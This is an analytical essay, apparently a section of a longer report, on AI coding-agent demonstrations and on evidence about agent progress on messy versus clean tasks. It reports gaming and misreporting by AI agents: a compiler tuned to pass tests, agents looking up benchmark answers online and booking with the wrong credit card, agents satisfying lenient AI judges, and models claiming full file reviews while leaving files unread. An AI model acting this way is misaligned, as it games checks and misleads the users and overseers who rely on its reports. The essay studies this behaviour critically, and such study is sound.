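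Lattner (2026), who built the major C compiler Clang, reviewed the design in *The Claude C Compiler*. He considers Claude's compiler a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at handling C programs in general, and he doubts that it will do well far beyond its test suite. He also says GCC and LLVM, another compiler project, were clearly in Claude's training data. The agents had no internet access, but they had probably already learned from the best existing solutions.

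### A browser in a week

Cursor demonstrated its AI agents with a web browser called FastRender. On 14 January 2026, the company announced that the agents had run for nearly a week and written more than a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

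Wilson Lin, the engineer behind FastRender, told Willison (2026) in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that he chose to build a browser partly because it is ambitious but well specified, and because people can see how well it works. The official standards for web pages were stored alongside the code, and agents often referred to them in their comments. In the project's earlier stages, agents also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. Rust's strict compiler provided another check.

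Nobody intervened during the week-long run, but people had done a lot of work before it. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several failed ways of organising the agents. In one, 20 agents coordinated through a shared file and spent so long waiting for one another that they did only as much work as one to three agents would.

The team also rewrote its instructions as it learned what it had left out. When told to implement the standards, agents worked extensively on obscure features that few websites use. Nobody had told them that pages should load reasonably fast, so the team had to add explicit instructions and time limits. An early version had a design that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin calls a failure of the initial specification. Cursor's agents therefore had trouble with unstated goals, but people fixed much of it between runs, and anyone who heard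 only about the final week would not have learned of the trouble or the fixes.

Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes tried to build the browser. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the developer reports getting 34 errors and finding no version among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not provided build instructions or identified a version that worked. The developer's minimum standard was that the browser should compile and display a simple page.

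Cursor soon added instructions, and by 19 January the browser ran on Willison's computer. Most of Google's home page looked right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). JavaScript, which many websites depend on, still didn't work because an agent had disabled it while others were building that part.

The broken builds were partly deliberate. When Lin's team required every change to be free of errors, one typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. So the team accepted a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin says a release would need a separate, cleaned-up version. Tolerating errors makes sense in an experiment on coordinating agents, but it meant the first outsiders to download the code got something that didn't work.

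The agents also borrowed parts of a browser that was supposed to be built from scratch, including a library that arranges elements on a page. Lin told Willison he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of systems the company sees. The company sells code analysis, so it has an interest in finding bad code. But Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer with browser experience, was also unimpressed. FastRender had grown to over three million lines of code, and according to DigitalToday, which relays an article from The Register, he said two other browser projects do more with less than a million.

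Cursor presented the browser as an experiment and never intended it for outside use. Much of that caution was lost as the news spread. Truell's "kind of works" became "a working browser" in the headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*. Fortune wrote in its headline that the agents had worked "with no human help", although Goldman's article quotes a Cursor engineer who wouldn't replace Chrome with the browser and warns about bugs, costs and security.

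### In defence of the happy path

One success is enough for a happy-path demonstration to show that something is possible. Carlini designed the compiler project to find out what models can barely do, so that people can prepare for what later models will do reliably. He had given the same project to earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project, so Opus 4.6's success was informative despite all the help it had.

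Such demonstrations can also change the minds of well-informed people. Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. After trying Cursor's browser, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. By the end of January, he had raised his prediction for 2029 to a production-grade browser built by a small team with AI assistance.

A clean demonstration also makes a product easier to understand. A sales manager who has never used an agent needs to see it fix an ordinary report before a discussion of missing refund rules will make much sense. Software tutorials leave out most of what can go wrong for the same reason.

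A demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds on only 30% of tasks still has a 30% chance of passing a single live demonstration. An audience would have to see an agent succeed on 29 tasks in a row to be 95% confident that it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like the ones in the demonstration.

### Ways to show the failures

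Some makers already publish their failures. Carlini's list of limitations, for example, let readers anticipate much of what later tests found. But a maker can list only the faults it knows about, as the "Hello world" bug suggests.

Releasing a project's code and full history lets other people find the difficulties that a demonstration leaves out. Lattner could study how Claude's compiler developed, and embedding-shapes could check 100 versions of Cursor's browser. Buyers can't do this with an agent that a company offers only as an online service, so the company has more control over what they learn.

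Records of agents' runs can reveal faults that a score doesn't show. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* published all its logs, and an AI-assisted review found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. The review also found that one scaffold had access to data it shouldn't have had. The paper excluded the results that this invalidated.

Buyers can learn more by testing an agent on their own work. The sales office could pick 20 past jobs before the seller sees them, leave the files as they were, and count every attempt. If the agent succeeded on 12, its true success rate on such jobs would probably lie between about 40% and 80%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the 95% that a clean demonstration might suggest. A private failure also hurts the seller less than a public one. In the presenter's example, if the loss from a failure fell below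 0.71, the seller would do better to choose the messy task too.

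## Is the gap between clean and messy tasks closing?

If an agent succeeds on 12 of the sales office's 20 past jobs this year, the office will want to know how many to expect next year. Agents will probably do better, because they are improving on nearly everything researchers measure. It is less clear whether they are improving as fast on messy work as on clean work. If they aren't, the office can't rely on benchmark trends to plan ahead.

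### A fixed delay or a growing one

If messiness shortens time horizons by a fixed factor, horizons on clean and messy tasks double equally often, and messy work trails by a constant delay:

delay = log₂(g) × D

Here g is the factor by which messiness shortens the horizon, and D is the doubling time of horizons. The logarithm is the number of doublings the messy horizon needs to reach the clean horizon's present length. METR's messiness slope implied that an agent's horizon is about six times shorter on the messiest tasks in its collections than on tasks of average messiness. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, the delay is about 10 months. With the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the delay is about 18 months. The delay therefore shrinks when progress speeds up, even if messiness still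 shortens horizons sixfold.

Agents may instead improve more slowly on messy tasks, so that the gap grows. In an invented example, clean horizons double every four months and messy ones every eight, starting from a sixfold gap. After two years, clean horizons are 64 times longer and messy ones eight times longer, so the gap is 48-fold. The time messy horizons need to reach the current length of clean ones has also grown, from about 21 months to about 45.

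### Evidence that both improve at the same pace

In METR's time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues compared progress on the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. They found no sign of a plateau, or of much slower progress, on the messier half.

Equal gains in percentage points can mean different growth in time horizons. If success rose from 40% to 80% on the cleaner tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones, time horizons would have grown about eightfold on the cleaner tasks and thirteenfold on the messier ones, based on the curve worked out earlier (with β at 0.86). Those starting rates are hypothetical, but the messier half did have lower success rates, so METR's result is compatible with messy tasks catching up slightly.

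The result is weaker evidence about very messy work, because no task in either half scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks an AI would have to do to automate a software engineer's job.

METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) covers a wider range of work. It estimates horizons from the published scores of nine benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were about 50 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they grew at a similar rate, so they stayed about two years behind. The delay formula gives nearly the same answer, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at four months per doubling.

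Self-driving improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. It was also the only measure that didn't come from a benchmark. This is weak evidence that progress is slower outside benchmarks, because it is only one case, a car needs far higher reliability than an office agent, and its software is a different kind of system. METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

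### Evidence that messy work improves more slowly

The most direct evidence that agents are improving more slowly on messy tasks comes from METR's study of maintainers, which compared maintainers' decisions with automated test scores for five models. The share of the models' work that maintainers would accept, adjusted for how often they accepted human work, rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the plausible range for this difference is about −1 to 20 points, which just includes zero.

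The result also depends on how METR calculates it:

| Comparison | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |

For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The comparison of leading models leaves out GPT-5. GPT-5 came late in the period and wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models, so it may account for part of the slowdown. METR considers the whole result only suggestive.

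Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, the gap could have widened because a constant proportion of passing code was unusable. That explains the difference as well as slower progress does, so the difference doesn't show that newer models write less acceptable code. The adjusted and unadjusted figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Averaged over the five models, adjusted acceptance was about 58% of the test score. If that ratio had stayed the same while test scores rose by 28 points, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points, 12 less than test scores. The measured shortfall was slightly smaller.

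Results on whole jobs don't settle the question either. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. One could cite the sixfold rise as evidence that messy work is catching up, or the gain of only 13 points as evidence that it is falling behind. The agents also had much larger budgets and a reviewer by the end of that period.

### The effect of a precise specification

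The gap can also widen because agents get much better at the cleanest tasks, even if their progress on messy work doesn't slow. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, shows how far agents can get when they know exactly what to produce. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation, run the original program on any input and study examples of the tests. Epoch AI says these materials "act as a precise specification".

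The agent can also check its code against the visible tests any number of times. To pass, its program must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a table of memorised answers would fail.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The low end of that range, two 40-hour weeks, is five times the 16 hours beyond which METR calls its time horizons unreliable. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but still failed the benchmark, which requires passing every test.

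Tom Adamczewski, one of the benchmark's authors, explains in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that agents can keep working for so long partly because the specification lets them track their progress. He describes his estimates of how long the tasks would take humans as guesses. The models had probably seen the original programs in training, but memorization is unlikely to explain most of the results. They rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorization in Epoch's check and failed on others that they seemed to have memorized.

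In June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the best overall score on MirrorCode, 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. MirrorCode can't show how much of this success depends on having a specification, because every task has one. Researchers could find out by withholding the original program, or half of its documentation, and rerunning the same agents.

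### How far the cleanest work has pulled ahead

In early 2026, Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on large software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had previously expected a factor of about four. He estimated that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and said that this gap didn't seem to be growing rapidly.

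With a four-month doubling time, these figures put METR's tasks about 17 months behind the cleanest ones, and the internal tasks another four to six months behind METR's. The estimates are one researcher's impressions, based partly on his own experiments, and Naam reads internal company data as showing that the gap with real work is widening. Still, the estimates suggest a way to reconcile the evidence, since progress on ordinary company work could be keeping pace with METR's benchmark while both fall further behind the cleanest tasks.

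Greenblatt's explanation is that when work is easy to check, developers can use the check to train the model, and the agent can use it to correct its mistakes while it works. Once an agent can recover from most of its mistakes, a longer task mainly takes more time, so each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

One commenter on the essay objects that many of these tasks also divide easily into small jobs. A large team who knew little about a program could rebuild it by fixing one failing test at a time, each working for only a few days. By that standard, the agents' horizon on these tasks might be days instead of months. Greenblatt broadly agrees. Part of the advantage of clean tasks may therefore come from dividing the work, so the gap might be smaller than these figures suggest for messy jobs that also divide well.

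### A day's work at OpenAI

Benchmarks don't show whether agents' progress extends to work that nobody prepared for them. Epoch AI looked for such progress in the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The analysis covers 41 core contributors between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to produce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch took the median estimate, divided those hours among the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each person's hours per day.

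| Quarter | Days on which a contributor merged work | Share with over 24 hours' worth of work | Approximate number of such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 2.0% | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% | 6 |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% | 47 |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 8.2% | 69 |

Epoch's main comparison is between 2% and 8%, but the 2% comes from only about two days. The rise since late 2025 is based on much more data. These contributors now sometimes produce more in a day than one person could write by hand in 24 hours.

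The hours are AI estimates, and on a typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. People also did some of the work, so the figures don't measure what agents can do alone. Epoch treats them as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. If agents write longer code than people would, that could also raise the estimates.

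The data can't show whether the gap between clean and messy tasks has changed. An engineer might give agents the well-defined parts of a feature and keep the unclear parts. Output would then rise quickly even if agents had made no progress on messy work.

### What could close the gap

Some improvements would reduce the penalty for messiness once, while others could speed up progress on messy work for years. For example, a company can start letting agents ask questions today, but this would be a one-time gain.

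Better memory could help more with messy tasks. Greenblatt reports in his April essay for Redwood Research that Claude Opus 4.6 could hold a million tokens of text, compared with 200,000 for Opus 4.5, and that it got much further into a task before stopping prematurely. Kwa and colleagues note that many new employees finish learning the job and start to be useful after about a month. An agent that could work on one thing for a month might learn an organisation's unwritten rules in the same way, in which case longer horizons on clean tasks would also help with messy ones.

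Developers can also train agents in messier environments, with conflicting files, changing data and simulated colleagues. Trinh and colleagues' small model learned to ask better questions by training on tasks with missing information, but it's unclear how far the benefits of such training would spread. Greenblatt thinks that judgement currently transfers poorly between fields, so practice on sales reports might do little to improve an agent's work on legal contracts.

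Where no test exists, an AI judge could supply the reward. For example, it might score a sales report by how many of a list of requirements it meets. Developers could then train agents on work that they can't check with a program. But the agents might learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing the work well. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was far too lenient with GPT-5.5, and training against it would reward the projects it wrongly passed. Greenblatt's impression is that AI systems are already improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where checking is hard.

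Progress on jobs with many requirements could also look sudden, as it did when models tried to reproduce the debate study. If each job has ten independent requirements, an agent that meets each requirement 70% of the time completes about 3% of jobs. An agent that meets each one 90% of the time completes 35%, and at 97% it completes 74%.

### What could keep it open

Training requires feedback, which some messy tasks can't provide quickly. A developer who had to wait six months to learn whether a redesigned sales report worked could try two designs a year, while an agent with a test suite can try hundreds of fixes in a day. Greenblatt also argues that developers generally can't afford to train agents on tasks that use as many resources as the most expensive real projects.

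Disputed standards are harder still, because faster feedback wouldn't resolve them. A judge trained on finance's way of counting refunds will mark the sales department's total as wrong. A model could learn to notice the dispute and ask who can settle it, but it can't settle the dispute itself.

Private knowledge limits what any developer can teach an agent in advance. The agent has to learn it inside the company, and what it learns there may be useless at the next one. New employees have the same problem and overcome it by staying, so whether agents can overcome it may depend mostly on whether they can remember what they learn over months.

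Greenblatt suspects that taste and judgement depend heavily on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. He estimates that progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall, though he adds that it may have sped up in 2026. If he is right, and agents' horizons on work that depends on judgement lengthen at that slower pace, the gap between this work and clean tasks will keep growing.

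In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected models that could answer expert-level science questions to affect the economy much more than they have. He suspects that something about long real-world tasks is inherently hard to fit into a benchmark. If so, agents could catch up on every messy benchmark and still fall short on the parts of real work that benchmark builders couldn't include.

### Greenblatt's forecast, six months on

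In April 2026, Greenblatt forecast progress on one part of the gap, agents' tendency to oversell their work, leave things out and stop early. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the top few obstacles to usefulness. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. He was more confident that agents would stop abandoning tasks for no good reason than that they would stop overselling.

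Greenblatt's forecast concerns tasks that are as hard for future agents as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and similar in scope and in how hard they are to check. It wouldn't come true just because a newer agent finished last year's tasks honestly. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer.

The best available evidence comes from Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests, which included several models released after April. Claude Opus 5 left files unread but still claimed a full review in about 36% of its runs. The figure was about 39% for Claude Fable 5 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5. These models therefore still often oversold their work, even on tasks they could do.

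Whether they do it much less is unknown, because the published comparison doesn't include Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were not tested either. The researchers also chose jobs that reliably produced the behaviour, and a file review differs from the long, loosely specified projects Greenblatt had in mind. The forecast runs until April 2027. Giving the same reviews to Opus 4.6 and the newest Claude model would show whether the 70% part is on track.
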